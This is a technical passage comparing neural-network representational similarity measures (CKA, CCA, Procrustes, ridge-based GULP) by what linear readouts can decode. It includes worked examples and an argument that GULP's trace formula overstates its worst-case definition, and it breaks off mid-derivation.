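# Comparing neural representations by what linear and ridge readouts can decode from them

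## Representations, linear readouts and the choice of what to ignore

A representational similarity measure quantifies how alike two neural networks are in their internal activity, rather than in their outputs. Researchers use these measures to test whether two networks that started training from different random weights have learned the same thing, which layers correspond across two architectures, or how closely an artificial network resembles a region of the brain. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty such measures, which often give conflicting results. Much of the conflict arises because the measures ignore different kinds of differences between networks. One line of work, most of it since 2022, uses prediction to choose what to ignore, and counts two networks as similar when simple predictors trained on each network's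 internal activity make similar predictions.

### A layer as a table of numbers

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. A layer consists of units, and each unit puts out one number per input, its activation. Feed the network n inputs, write down the activations of one layer with a row per input and a column per unit, and the result is that layer's representation matrix. Here is an invented layer with two units and four photographs:

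| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, centered | Unit 2, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog by day | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog at night | 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Truck by day | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Truck at night | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The last two columns show the effect of centering, which means subtracting each column's average from its entries. This removes any constant that a unit adds to all its outputs. The centered values make it easy to see that unit 1 separates dogs from trucks and unit 2 separates day from night.

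Suppose a second network has learned exactly these two distinctions, but with the units in the opposite order. The order is arbitrary because it depends on the random initial weights. Yet the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two centered matrices add up to 40. Each matrix has a sum of squares of 20, so 40 is the total we would get if the two matrices were unrelated. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, use this kind of reshuffling to make the general point that the rows of two representation matrices correspond, because the inputs are the same, but the columns do not.

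Searching for the best one-to-one matching of units would fix that case, but it would not help with a third network whose first unit gives 2.1, 0.7, −0.7 and −2.1 on the four photographs and whose second gives −0.7, −2.1, 2.1 and 0.7. Neither unit resembles any in the table, but adding the two and dividing by √2 recovers the day-and-night unit (up to rounding). The third network is the first one rotated by 45 degrees, which spreads each distinction over both units.

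Trained networks seem to spread information in this way. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They found that 25 well-chosen directions in a layer of 512 units supported nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. When they kept only the 100 individual units most important to the top directions, accuracy was lower than with the first 20 directions. The useful directions were mixtures of units, so comparing individual units would have missed them.

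### Linear readouts and ridge regression

A readout predicts a target value from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. If X is the centered representation matrix, with one row for each of n inputs, and w lists one weight per unit, then the predictions are Xw. The readout task is a list z of target values, one per input, such as +1 for dogs and −1 for trucks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the best-known such readout, the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations of an intermediate layer. In their experiments, classes became steadily easier to separate linearly from one layer to the next.

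The simplest way to pick the weights is ordinary least squares, which minimises the average squared error. Its solution, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz, requires inverting a matrix, and that goes badly when some units nearly duplicate others and fails altogether when units outnumber inputs. Hoerl and Kennard proposed a remedy in 1970, ridge regression, which adds a charge for large weights. In the form that Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, use, ridge regression minimises

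(1/n)‖z − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖·‖² is a sum of squares and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

ŵ = (C + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀz / n, with C = XᵀX / n.

C is the covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix. The diagonal of C contains each unit's variance, and the other entries measure how pairs of units vary together. Every eigenvalue of C + λI is at least λ, so the inverse always exists, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out for an equivalent form.

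In the invented layer, the two units have variances 4 and 1 and do not vary together. With λ = 1, the ridge weight on unit 1 for the dog-or-truck task is 2/(4 + 1) = 0.4, so the predictions are ±0.8 where the targets are ±1. For the day-or-night task, the weight on unit 2 is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the predictions are only ±0.5. In general, ridge regression recovers the fraction v/(v + λ) of the target along a principal direction with variance v. It therefore recovers large-variance directions almost completely and small-variance directions poorly, even though both tasks are perfectly solvable from this layer.

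### Why a rotation leaves ridge predictions alone and a stretch does not

Any invertible linear map of the layer amounts to multiplying X by an invertible matrix A. Put XA in place of X in the ridge solution, and the predictions become

X (C + λ(AAᵀ)⁻¹)⁻¹ Xᵀz / n.

The map A appears in the formula only in the term λAAᵀ. If A is orthogonal, such as a rotation, a reflection or a reordering of units, then AAᵀ = I and the formula gives the original predictions. The weights undergo the same transformation as the units, which does not change the length of the weight vector or, therefore, its penalty.

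Stretching a representation, however, can change the ridge predictions. If we double the output of unit 2, its variance rises from 1 to 4, so the day-or-night predictions rise from ±0.5 to ±0.8. The layer contains the same information as before, but a readout can now decode it with smaller weights. Under ordinary least squares (λ = 0), the matrix A drops out of the formula, and no invertible map changes the predictions, because least squares doesn't penalize the large weights needed to amplify a faint unit, as ridge regression does.

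Harris (2019), in *Characterizing the invariances of learning algorithms using category theory*, derived both facts, and the counterexample needs only one training point. With input b and target 1, the ridge weight is b/(b² + λ). If the input is multiplied by c, the weight must be divided by c to keep the predictions the same. The ridge weight instead becomes bc/(b²c² + λ), which equals the required value for a general c only when λ = 0.

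Statisticians usually regard the ridge estimator's dependence on scale as a nuisance. *Linear Model and Extensions* describes it as an obvious problem and reports the usual fix, which is to standardise every variable first. That makes sense for variables such as height and income, whose units are chosen by convention. But the relative scales inside a trained network result from training, and people disagree about whether a comparison should discard them.

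### CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance

Three older measures recur throughout this literature, though none was originally connected to readout tasks. Below, X and Y are the centered representation matrices of two layers on the same inputs, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks by the similarities between their inputs' activations, so it doesn't need to match units. The matrix XXᵀ holds the inner product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, so it shows which photographs have similar activations in the layer. YYᵀ does the same for the other network, and the two matrices are the same size even if the layers have different numbers of units. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as vectors.

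Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the units in X and the weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller layer, with p units, has no directions left. The mean squared CCA similarity is the average of the squared correlations ρ₁², …, ρₚ². To write this average as a matrix formula, we first whiten each layer, rescaling and decorrelating its directions until all have equal variance. Whitening X gives Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and whitening Y gives Q_Y in the same way.

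Procrustes distance is the gap that remains between two clouds of points after one is rotated or reflected to lie as close as possible to the other. Its square is the minimum of ‖X − YR‖² over orthogonal matrices R, which has a closed form involving the nuclear norm ‖·‖∗, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Layers of different widths need padding or projection first. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) also divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm, so the squared distance lies between 0 and 2.

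The last two columns of the table below show the result of each measure when the invented layer is compared first with a rotated copy of itself and then with a copy in which unit 2 is doubled.

| Measure | Formula | Invariance group | Rotated copy | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Orthogonal maps and uniform scaling | 1 | 0.86 |
| Mean squared CCA | ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p | All invertible linear maps | 1 | 1 |
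| Squared Procrustes distance | ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗ | Orthogonal maps; also uniform scaling once both norms are 1 | 0 | 0.10 (norms set to 1) |

Centering makes all three invariant to constant shifts as well. Uniform scaling, which multiplies every unit by the same factor, changes ridge predictions at a fixed λ, so both layers are usually rescaled to a common overall size before fitting.

CKA and CCA are more closely related than their definitions suggest. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) rewrote both as sums of squared overlaps between pairs of principal directions, one from each network. CCA counts all pairs equally, while CKA weights each pair by the variance that its two directions carry. Choosing between them therefore means deciding whether low-variance directions should count as much as high-variance ones.

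### The dispute over invertible linear maps

Raghu and colleagues largely ignored invertible linear maps when comparing layers. They defined a layer as the subspace that its units span, which does not change when such a map mixes or rescales the units. They trained two small networks on the same toy regression problem from different starting points. The two penultimate layers looked unrelated when plotted unit by unit, but the curves were nearly identical up to sign when plotted along the directions that their method found. The method, SVCCA, keeps only the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance before running CCA, so it does ignore the directions with the least variance. Ignoring invertible maps also makes sense given how networks compute, because the next layer can undo them completely. A fully connected layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W, so replacing X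 by XA and W by A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged.

Kornblith and colleagues granted that this was intuitive but argued that the resulting invariance was still too permissive. Their first objection is a theorem about layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs and whose matrices have full rank. Any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score to all such layers of the same width, because an invertible map can turn any one of them into any other. To prove this, they take two n × p matrices X and Y of rank n, extend each to an invertible square matrix by adding rows that span its null space, and use the extended matrices to obtain an invertible A with XA = Y.

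Centering removes one dimension, so for centered data the collapse begins one unit earlier. With four photographs, a three-unit layer from a trained network and a three-unit layer of random numbers would get a perfect CCA score. With that many units, least squares can fit any centered target exactly, so the two layers give the same predictions on those photographs, though their predictions on new ones may differ. This is a problem in practice because some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has examples.

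Collecting more inputs would address the problem raised by the theorem, but the other objections to ignoring stretches apply at any sample size. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions of largest variance, so stretching the input can change the result when training stops early. Rotating the input has no such effect if the initial weights have no preferred direction. Scale is also consistent across networks. Kornblith and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 images along the top two principal components of a layer and found similar pictures in networks trained from different random starts. A measure that ignores stretches cannot distinguish two networks that agree only on their large components from two that agree only on their small ones.

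A measure that is unaffected by rotations, reflections and separate rescalings of each unit is also unaffected by every other invertible linear map. This is because every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by separate rescalings and then another rotation or reflection.

Their main experiment was a layer-matching test. They trained ten convolutional networks of identical design from different random starts and checked how often the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same position. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, against 10.6% for mean squared CCA and 15.1% for the better of two SVCCA scores. CKA did not have this large advantage in Transformers, the architecture behind language models. In ten translation models, mean squared CCA identified between 87.8% and 95.3% of sublayers and linear CKA between 73.6% and 95.6%, depending on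 where in the sublayer the activations came from. The inputs were 75,804 word tokens, far more than such a layer has units, so the theorem's collapse did not apply. The test supports the claim that CCA fails in some settings where CKA works, but it is weaker evidence that stretches always matter.

Batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales each unit to a standard range, can be used to argue for or against a measure that ignores invertible linear maps. Raghu and colleagues noted that their measure rated such layers as almost identical to the layers just before them, as expected from its invariance. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) observes that batch normalisation is an invertible linear map but changes a network's behaviour, and doubts that a measure should ignore it. Both views can be right, because later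 layers could absorb the rescaling if their weights were adjusted, but will respond differently if their weights stay fixed.

A more recent argument supports the larger group, at least in certain places. A Transformer's attention mechanism compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector by their inner product. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that applying any invertible matrix to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys leaves every inner product, and so what the model computes, unchanged. Angles and lengths among the queries therefore depend on the particular setting of the weights. Training may still favour some settings over others, but a CKA score computed on the queries is not a property of the function that the model computes. The same change has no effect on the residual stream, the running total that Transformer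 layers read from and add to, so it gives no reason to reject angles there. The maps that a measure ought to ignore can therefore differ between two points in one model.

### Ridge-CCA, and a reader as the judge

Kornblith and colleagues considered ridge-CCA as a compromise between CCA and linear CKA. This method, which Vinod introduced in 1976 as "canonical ridge", adds a penalty on the weights to the CCA objective. Each direction in the sum over pairs of principal directions gets a weight of the form v/(v + κ), where v measures its variance and κ is the penalty. With suitable normalisation, the score runs from mean squared CCA at κ = 0 to linear CKA as κ grows without limit.

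They set it aside in an appendix, mostly for practical reasons. Someone has to choose the penalties, which makes the method awkward for exploratory work. Cross-validation could choose them, but it takes a lot of computation, and the resulting estimate would depend on the sample size. They also objected on conceptual grounds that regularisation improves a mapping between two networks but makes the meaning of "similarity", which they wanted to measure, more ambiguous.

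The weight v/(v + κ) has the same form as the fraction of a target that ridge regression recovers from a direction of variance v. In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) base their reply on this connection. Their distance, GULP, compares the predictions of optimal ridge readouts from two representations, and they show that it describes the same geometry as ridge-CCA. They argue that the penalty has a clear meaning, because it belongs to the predictor that someone will train on the representation, and that being able to vary it is an advantage. To that extent this seems to answer the conceptual complaint, but not the practical one, since a user must still pick a value.

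The reply relies on a different way of choosing an invariance, which is to ignore any differences between representations that don't affect what a readout could extract from them. Boix-Adserà and colleagues call two representations similar if and only if they are equally useful as inputs to later linear prediction tasks. Harvey and colleagues justify this by arguing that whatever a linear readout can decode from a layer is readily available to the layers or brain regions immediately downstream. It may therefore indicate what the layer does for the whole system, though they allow that it may be an imperfect indicator. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, conclude from this approach that no universal, off-the-shelf measure of similarity exists, and that anyone comparing two networks must first specify which predictors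 the readout may use.

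## How GULP measures disagreement between ridge predictions

GULP fixes the readout as a ridge regression with a chosen penalty λ, but does not fix the task. Earlier studies with linear probes had to pick a task, such as a set of class labels, and two layers that support similar predictions for one task may not do so for another. Boix-Adserà and colleagues instead look for the task on which the two readouts disagree most. The name stands for "GULP is Uniform Linear Probing", where "uniform" means that one number bounds the disagreement on every task up to a given size. Their formula for that number overstates the disagreement, although most of what they prove about GULP remains true.

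### The largest gap between two readouts

The definition of GULP uses a distribution of inputs, such as all the photographs a network might receive, instead of a fixed list of n inputs. Let x be a random input from that distribution, and let φ(x) and ψ(x) be the two layers' activation vectors for x. E stands for the average over random inputs. A readout task is now a function η that assigns a target value η(x) to every input. If real labels are noisy, η(x) is the average label for input x. The noise around that average does not change the optimal readout, because the readout minimises squared error.

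The optimal ridge readout from φ has the weights β that minimise

E(βᵀφ(x) − η(x))² + λ‖β‖²,

and the readout from ψ has the weights γ that solve the same problem with ψ in place of φ. The distance is the largest root-mean-square gap between the two readouts' predictions:

W(φ, ψ) = max √E(βᵀφ(x) − γᵀψ(x))², over all η with E η(x)² ≤ 1.

Without the limit on η, the gap would have no maximum, because multiplying the targets by ten multiplies the ridge predictions, and therefore the gap, by ten. Targets of +1 for dogs and −1 for trucks just meet the limit. Both readouts are fitted to the whole distribution, so the gap excludes errors from fitting on a small training set.

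W compares predictions rather than accuracies. If the gap between two readouts' predictions is small, the readouts must be about equally accurate, because their root-mean-square errors cannot differ by more than the gap. But two readouts can be equally accurate on a task and still make different predictions, and W measures that difference. In this respect the definition is stricter than its motivation, which was that similar representations are equally useful for later prediction.

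### Normalisation and the meaning of λ

Before comparing two representations, Boix-Adserà and colleagues center each one and rescale it so that E‖φ(x)‖² = 1. The variances of its units then add up to 1, and constant shifts and uniform scaling do not change the distance. They also assume that the covariance matrices are invertible, which loses no generality because we can drop any direction in which a layer never varies.

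After this step, the v in the recovered fraction v/(v + λ) is a direction's share of the layer's total variance, so λ is measured relative to that total. With λ = 0.1, a direction that carries a tenth of the layer's variance recovers half of the target. If a layer spreads its variance evenly over 1,000 directions, each has a variance of 0.001 and recovers only about 1%. The same λ therefore shrinks predictions much more for a layer with many equally strong directions than for one with a few dominant directions.

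In the invented layer of four photographs, the two units had variances of 4 and 1, which become 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. In the stretched copy, where the second unit is doubled, both variances become 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the original layer recovers 80% of the dog-or-truck target and 50% of the day-or-night target, while the stretched copy recovers 71% of each. The gaps are 0.086 and 0.214, so day-or-night is the worst task and W = 0.214.

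### Deriving the trace formula

In that example we could find the worst task by inspection, because the two layers shared their principal directions. In general they do not, so we need a formula. The derivation starts from the ridge weights. Let C_φ = E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ] be the covariance matrix of the first layer, and write M_φ = (C_φ + λI)⁻¹. The ridge solution then has the same form as for a finite sample:

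β = M_φ E[φ(x′)η(x′)],

where x′ is a second random input, independent of x. The prediction at x is then

βᵀφ(x) = E′[k_φ(x, x′) η(x′)], with k_φ(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀM_φφ(x′),

where E′ averages over x′ only. Every prediction is a weighted average of the targets at all inputs, and k_φ(x, x′) is the weight that the target at x′ has in the prediction at x. The operation that turns η into predictions in this way is the smoother K_φ, the counterpart for a whole distribution of the smoother matrix for n inputs.

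The second layer has its own weights k_ψ, so the gap between the two predictions at x is E′[D(x, x′) η(x′)], with D = k_φ − k_ψ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this average is at most E′D(x, x′)² times E′η(x′)², and the second factor is at most 1. Averaging over x gives

W² ≤ E D(x, x′)².

The right-hand side no longer contains a task. To compute it, we expand the square. The first term is the average of φ(x)ᵀM_φφ(x′)φ(x′)ᵀM_φφ(x). Averaging over x′ turns the middle product φ(x′)φ(x′)ᵀ into C_φ. What remains is a single number, so it equals its own trace, and inside a trace we can move φ(x)ᵀ from the front to the back. Averaging over x then gives tr(M_φC_φM_φC_φ). The same steps work for the other terms, with C_φψ = E[φ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ] for the covariances between the layers, and the result is

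d² = tr(M_φC_φM_φC_φ) + tr(M_ψC_ψM_ψC_ψ) − 2 tr(M_φC_φψM_ψC_φψᵀ).

The last trace is the ridge-CCA similarity. The formula becomes easier to read in terms of principal directions, the form that Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur (2025), in *Uniform Kernel Prober*, use for a finite sample in their extension of GULP to nonlinear readouts. Let aᵢ be the fraction v/(v + λ) that the first layer recovers along its i-th direction, let bⱼ be the same fraction for the second layer's j-th direction, and let rᵢⱼ be the correlation between the two directions. Then

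d² = Σᵢ aᵢ² + Σⱼ bⱼ² − 2 Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼrᵢⱼ².

Each layer adds the strength of its own readable directions, and the last sum subtracts what the two layers share. For the invented layer and its stretched copy, d = 0.231, slightly more than the true worst case of 0.214.

### Why the formula is larger than the worst case

Boix-Adserà and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that W² equals the average of D(x, x′)², and they derive the trace formula from this in Proposition 1. In the proof of the lemma, they write the squared gap as an average over x of a term that depends on η, then maximise that term separately for each x. This replaces the maximum of an average with an average of maxima, which is at least as large and usually larger. The two are equal only if the same task is the worst at every input.

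A small example shows how large the difference can be. Let an input consist of four independent fair coin flips s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, each +1 or −1. The first representation is (s₁, s₂)/√2 and the second is (s₃, s₄)/√2. The two representations are independent, and each has two uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1/2. With λ = 1/2, C_φ and C_ψ both equal I/2, and M_φ and M_ψ both equal I. Each of the first two traces is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 and the third is zero, so the formula gives d = 1.

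The true worst case can be found among targets of the form a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃ + a₄s₄, because no other part of a target affects either readout's predictions. Each readout recovers half of the part that lies along its own coordinates, so the predictions are (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂)/2 and (a₃s₃ + a₄s₄)/2. The mean square of their difference is (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²)/4, which is at most 1/4 for a task of permitted size. The true worst case is therefore W = 1/2, half of what the formula gives. The target s₁ reaches it, since one readout predicts s₁/2 and the other predicts zero. The target (s₁ + s₃)/√2 also reaches it, and the two readouts are equally accurate on that target.

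The extra factor of two comes from letting the task change with the input. At the input where all four flips are +1, the task with the largest gap is (s₁ + s₂ − s₃ − s₄)/2, and the gap there is 1. At any input, the gap for this task is (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)/4. Its size is 1 at two of the 16 inputs, 1/2 at eight and 0 at the other six, so its root mean square is 1/2. The formula gives 1 because it averages the largest gap at each input, which is always 1, even though no single task has a gap of 1 at every input.

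### Two norms of one difference

W and d are both norms of K_φ − K_ψ, the difference between the two smoothers. The statistics paper *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2026) gives the standard definitions. The operator norm is the greatest length an operator can give to a vector of length at most 1. To get the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, we apply the operator to each member of a complete set of perpendicular unit vectors, add up the squared lengths of the results and take the square root. For matrices, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is the Frobenius norm.

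The definition of W is exactly the operator norm, with η as the vector. The trace formula gives the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. If the difference has eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and so on, then

W = max |μᵢ| and d = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …).

In the coin example, the nonzero eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and −1/2, which again gives norms of 1/2 and 1. The two norms are equal only if the difference has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, that is, rank at most one.

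With GULP's normalisation and λ > 0, the difference K_φ − K_ψ can never have rank one. If it had rank one with a positive eigenvalue, K_φ would be at least as large as K_ψ along every direction and strictly larger along some. Reversing v/(v + λ) recovers each layer's variances from its smoother and preserves this ordering, so φ would have more total variance than ψ. But the normalisation sets both totals to 1. A negative eigenvalue leads to the same contradiction with the layers swapped. The formula therefore exceeds the worst case for every pair of representations at nonzero distance.

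The excess depends on how many directions contribute. Two layers with p and q units give at most p + q nonzero eigenvalues, so W ≤ d ≤ W√(p + q). For two layers of 2,000 units the factor could be as large as 63. The coin example extends easily to show the growth. Give each representation m uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1/m, let the two share nothing, and keep λ = 1/2:

| Coordinates per representation (m) | True worst case W | Trace formula d | Ratio |
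|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 32 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 8 |

The first two rows show that the formula can also reverse an ordering. It assigns a larger distance to the pair with two coordinates than to the pair with one, but the worst-case gap is smaller for the pair with two. Rescaling d would therefore not remove the discrepancy.

A GULP value of 1 or more cannot be a worst-case gap. The eigenvalues of a smoother lie between 0 and 1/(1 + λ), so the worst-case gap W is always below 1. The GULP formula has an upper bound of 1/√(2λ), which is about 7 when λ = 0.01.

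The version that Boix-Adserà and colleagues published in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference, repeats the definition and the lemma without correction. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur take the same step when proving their more general result. Harvey and colleagues correctly derive the Frobenius norm in a different way, as an average over random tasks. They also describe it as an approximation to GULP's definition for a whole distribution, but the estimate approaches d rather than W with more data.

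Despite the error, a small d still ensures that the two readouts make similar predictions on every permitted task, because W is never larger than d. A large d ensures only that some task has a gap of at least d/√(p + q). Boix-Adserà and colleagues call GULP a worst-case gap over all ridge regression tasks. This is true of their definition but not of the numbers in their experiments, which all come from the formula.

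The true worst case, W, can be computed on a sample as the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between two smoother matrices, but it may not be more useful than d. For small λ, W is close to 1 as soon as one layer has a single strong direction that the other lacks, so it hardly distinguishes two layers that differ in one respect from two layers with nothing in common. d does distinguish them, because it adds up the disagreement over all directions. W is the right choice for a guarantee about any one future task, while d seems better suited to mapping how far apart many networks are.

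### The triangle inequality

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove GULP's other properties from the formula, and those proofs do not depend on the faulty lemma in any important way. They are valid for d as they stand, and the same properties hold for W.

Orthogonal maps do not change ridge predictions, so they change neither norm. Both norms also satisfy the triangle inequality, as every norm does. Each representation φ has a function k_φ(x, x′), and d is the straight-line distance between two such functions. Layers of different widths can be compared because k_φ depends only on pairs of inputs.

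Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur point out that two networks' distances to a shared baseline limit how far apart they can be, without a direct comparison. If one group finds a distance of 0.3 between a baseline network and its own, and another group finds 0.4 between the same baseline and a third network, then the two new networks are at most 0.7 apart. Both measurements must use the same λ and the same distribution of inputs.

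They add that CKA does not allow such reasoning, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues also deny that CKA yields a distance of this kind. That is correct for 1 − CKA but not for its square root. Because CKA is a cosine, √(1 − CKA) is the straight-line distance between two unit vectors, divided by √2. It therefore also obeys the triangle inequality, which is thus no reason to prefer GULP.

### When the distance is zero

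GULP is a pseudometric, which means that two different representations can be at distance zero. By the main structural theorem, for λ > 0, the distance is zero exactly when the two representations have the same number of dimensions and some orthogonal matrix U satisfies φ(x) = Uψ(x) for almost every input. The theorem holds for both W and d because both are norms of K_φ − K_ψ, so each is zero exactly when K_φ = K_ψ.

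One direction holds because orthogonal maps do not change a smoother. To prove the converse, Boix-Adserà and colleagues first rescale each representation, defining φ̃(x) = M_φ^(1/2)φ(x) and ψ̃ in the same way. Then k_φ(x, x′) is the inner product of φ̃(x) and φ̃(x′), and likewise for ψ. If the distance is zero, k_φ and k_ψ agree for almost every pair of inputs, so the two rescaled representations have the same inner products on those pairs.

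Inner products determine a set of vectors up to a rotation or reflection, so there is an orthogonal U with φ̃ = Uψ̃. This is a standard fact for finitely many vectors. The proof extends it to a distribution by drawing random inputs one after another. Once the vectors drawn so far span the space, U is fixed.

The last step is to undo the rescaling. Along a principal direction where φ has variance v, φ̃ has variance v/(v + λ). U can only match directions of ψ̃ with directions of φ̃ that have the same rescaled variance. For λ > 0, different values of v give different values of v/(v + λ), so matched directions also had the same variance before the rescaling. They were therefore rescaled by the same factor, and removing it leaves φ = Uψ. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur give another proof, which compares the eigenfunctions of the two smoothers but relies on the same fact about v/(v + λ).

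The last step fails when λ = 0, because every direction then has a rescaled variance of 1 and the original scales are lost. The distance is then zero whenever an invertible linear map connects the two representations, as with CCA.

By the theorem, any penalty above zero makes GULP sensitive to stretches, but the sensitivity can be tiny when the penalty is small. For the invented layer and its stretched copy, d falls from 0.231 at λ = 0.2 to 0.003 at λ = 0.001. The distance changes smoothly as λ approaches 0, even though the set of representations that GULP treats as identical changes abruptly at λ = 0.

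### Estimating GULP from a sample

In practice we have n inputs and not the whole distribution. Boix-Adserà and colleagues use a plug-in estimator, which replaces each covariance matrix in the trace formula by its average over the sample. (The version in their main text keeps the true covariance in two places, but this must be a misprint, since the appendix uses sample averages throughout.) If X and Y are the two centered and normalised representation matrices, the estimator is

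d̂ = ‖K_X − K_Y‖, with K_X = X(XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ/n,

and K_Y has the same form. It needs no labels, only the activations of both networks on the same inputs.

Their Theorem 3 limits the error. Suppose that activation vectors never have a squared length above 1, that λ is between 0 and 1, and that the layers have p and q units. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|d̂² − d²| ≤ const × λ⁻³ √(log((p + q)/δ)/n).

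The error shrinks like n^(−1/2), as it does for an ordinary average, but grows quickly as λ falls. The factor λ⁻³ comes from inverting the covariance matrices. An error in C_φ can grow by a factor of λ⁻² when we invert C_φ + λI. The weights k_φ, whose size can reach 1/λ, contribute the remaining factor of 1/λ.

Because the normalisation makes the average squared length equal to 1, requiring that no squared length exceed 1 forces every activation vector to have a length of exactly 1. Real layers do not satisfy this in general. A lemma in the appendix allows any upper limit B on the squared length, and the main factor in the bound then becomes (B/λ)³.

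The theorem shows that the estimator converges, but it is little help in choosing n. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur derive a similar bound with explicit constants and no dependence on the number of units. With B = 1, λ = 1, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, their bound on the error in d² is about 0.38, while d² itself cannot exceed 0.5. With λ = 0.01, the bound is above 250,000, while d² cannot exceed 50. Reducing this bound to 1 would take about 600 trillion inputs.

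In practice, estimates are far more stable than these bounds guarantee. Boix-Adserà and colleagues took 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and estimated the distance for each of the 66 pairs twice, from independent samples. With 2,000 or more inputs, the difference between the two estimates was on average at most 2% of their sum, or about 4% of either estimate.

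Agreement between two samples shows that random error is small, but both estimates could be wrong in the same direction. This can happen with wide layers and small penalties. If both layers have at least as many units as there are inputs and λ is close to zero, d̂ is close to zero whatever the networks have learned, as happens with CCA. The ImageNet layers that Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared had between 400 and 4,096 units, so at n = 2,000 some had more units than there were inputs.

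Boix-Adserà and colleagues acknowledge that any remaining error would be mostly bias. They infer that this error is small because the estimates stabilize as the sample grows towards 10,000 inputs. But their reference value is the estimate at 10,000, so the comparison cannot reveal a bias that is still present at that size. The evidence is good for moderate λ and weaker for the smallest values. At λ = 0, numerical problems kept them from plotting any comparison for samples of 2,000 or fewer.

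GULP takes little computation by the standards of deep learning. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur say that both their own estimator and GULP need on the order of n³ operations for n inputs, because they invert matrices with one row per input. For GULP we can work with the covariance matrices instead, which takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for layers of p units. With 10,000 inputs and 2,000 units, that is about twenty times fewer. Boix-Adserà and colleagues ran their full convergence experiment, with 66 pairs, two trials and a range of sample sizes, in 11 minutes on a single graphics processor.

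## CKA, CCA and GULP as averages over readout tasks

GULP's formula overstates the worst disagreement between two ridge readouts, but it equals their average disagreement over a suitable collection of tasks. Harvey and colleagues started from this average and showed that CKA and CCA are averages over the same collection, but differ from GULP in the kind of readout they assume and in how they compare its predictions. These tasks are random and look little like the ones people train readouts on, so we also need to know how much the scores depend on this choice of tasks.

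### A readout with two costs

For a centered representation matrix X with n inputs and a target z, Harvey and colleagues choose the readout weights w that maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG(X)w.

The first term is large when the predictions Xw line up with the target. The second is a cost, in which G(X) is a positive definite matrix that may depend on the layer. All the cases below have G = aC + bI, where C is the layer's covariance matrix, so that

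wᵀGw = (a/n)‖Xw‖² + b‖w‖².

The number a sets the penalty on large predictions, and b sets the penalty on large weights. If the readout is a neuron that receives signals from the layer, a stands for the energy it uses to fire and b for the resources it needs to build and maintain strong synapses.

Setting the gradient to zero gives w = G⁻¹Xᵀz/n. For a = 1 and b = λ, this is the ridge solution, because multiplying the objective by −2 and adding the constant ‖z‖²/n gives the ridge objective.

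When a = 0, the objective rewards predictions that align with the target but does not require them to match its size. Doubling b halves every prediction, and neither scale is more correct. Such a readout makes sense if noise of a fixed strength corrupts its output, because a larger signal is then easier to distinguish from the noise.

In every case the predictions are K_Xz, with the smoother matrix

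K_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/n.

K_X multiplies the target's component along a principal direction with variance v by v/(av + b). For ridge regression, this factor is v/(v + λ).

### From one task to an average over tasks

For two layers and one task, Harvey and colleagues define the decoding similarity as the inner product of the two readouts' predictions. Because smoother matrices are symmetric, it equals

(K_Xz)ᵀ(K_Yz) = zᵀK_XK_Yz.

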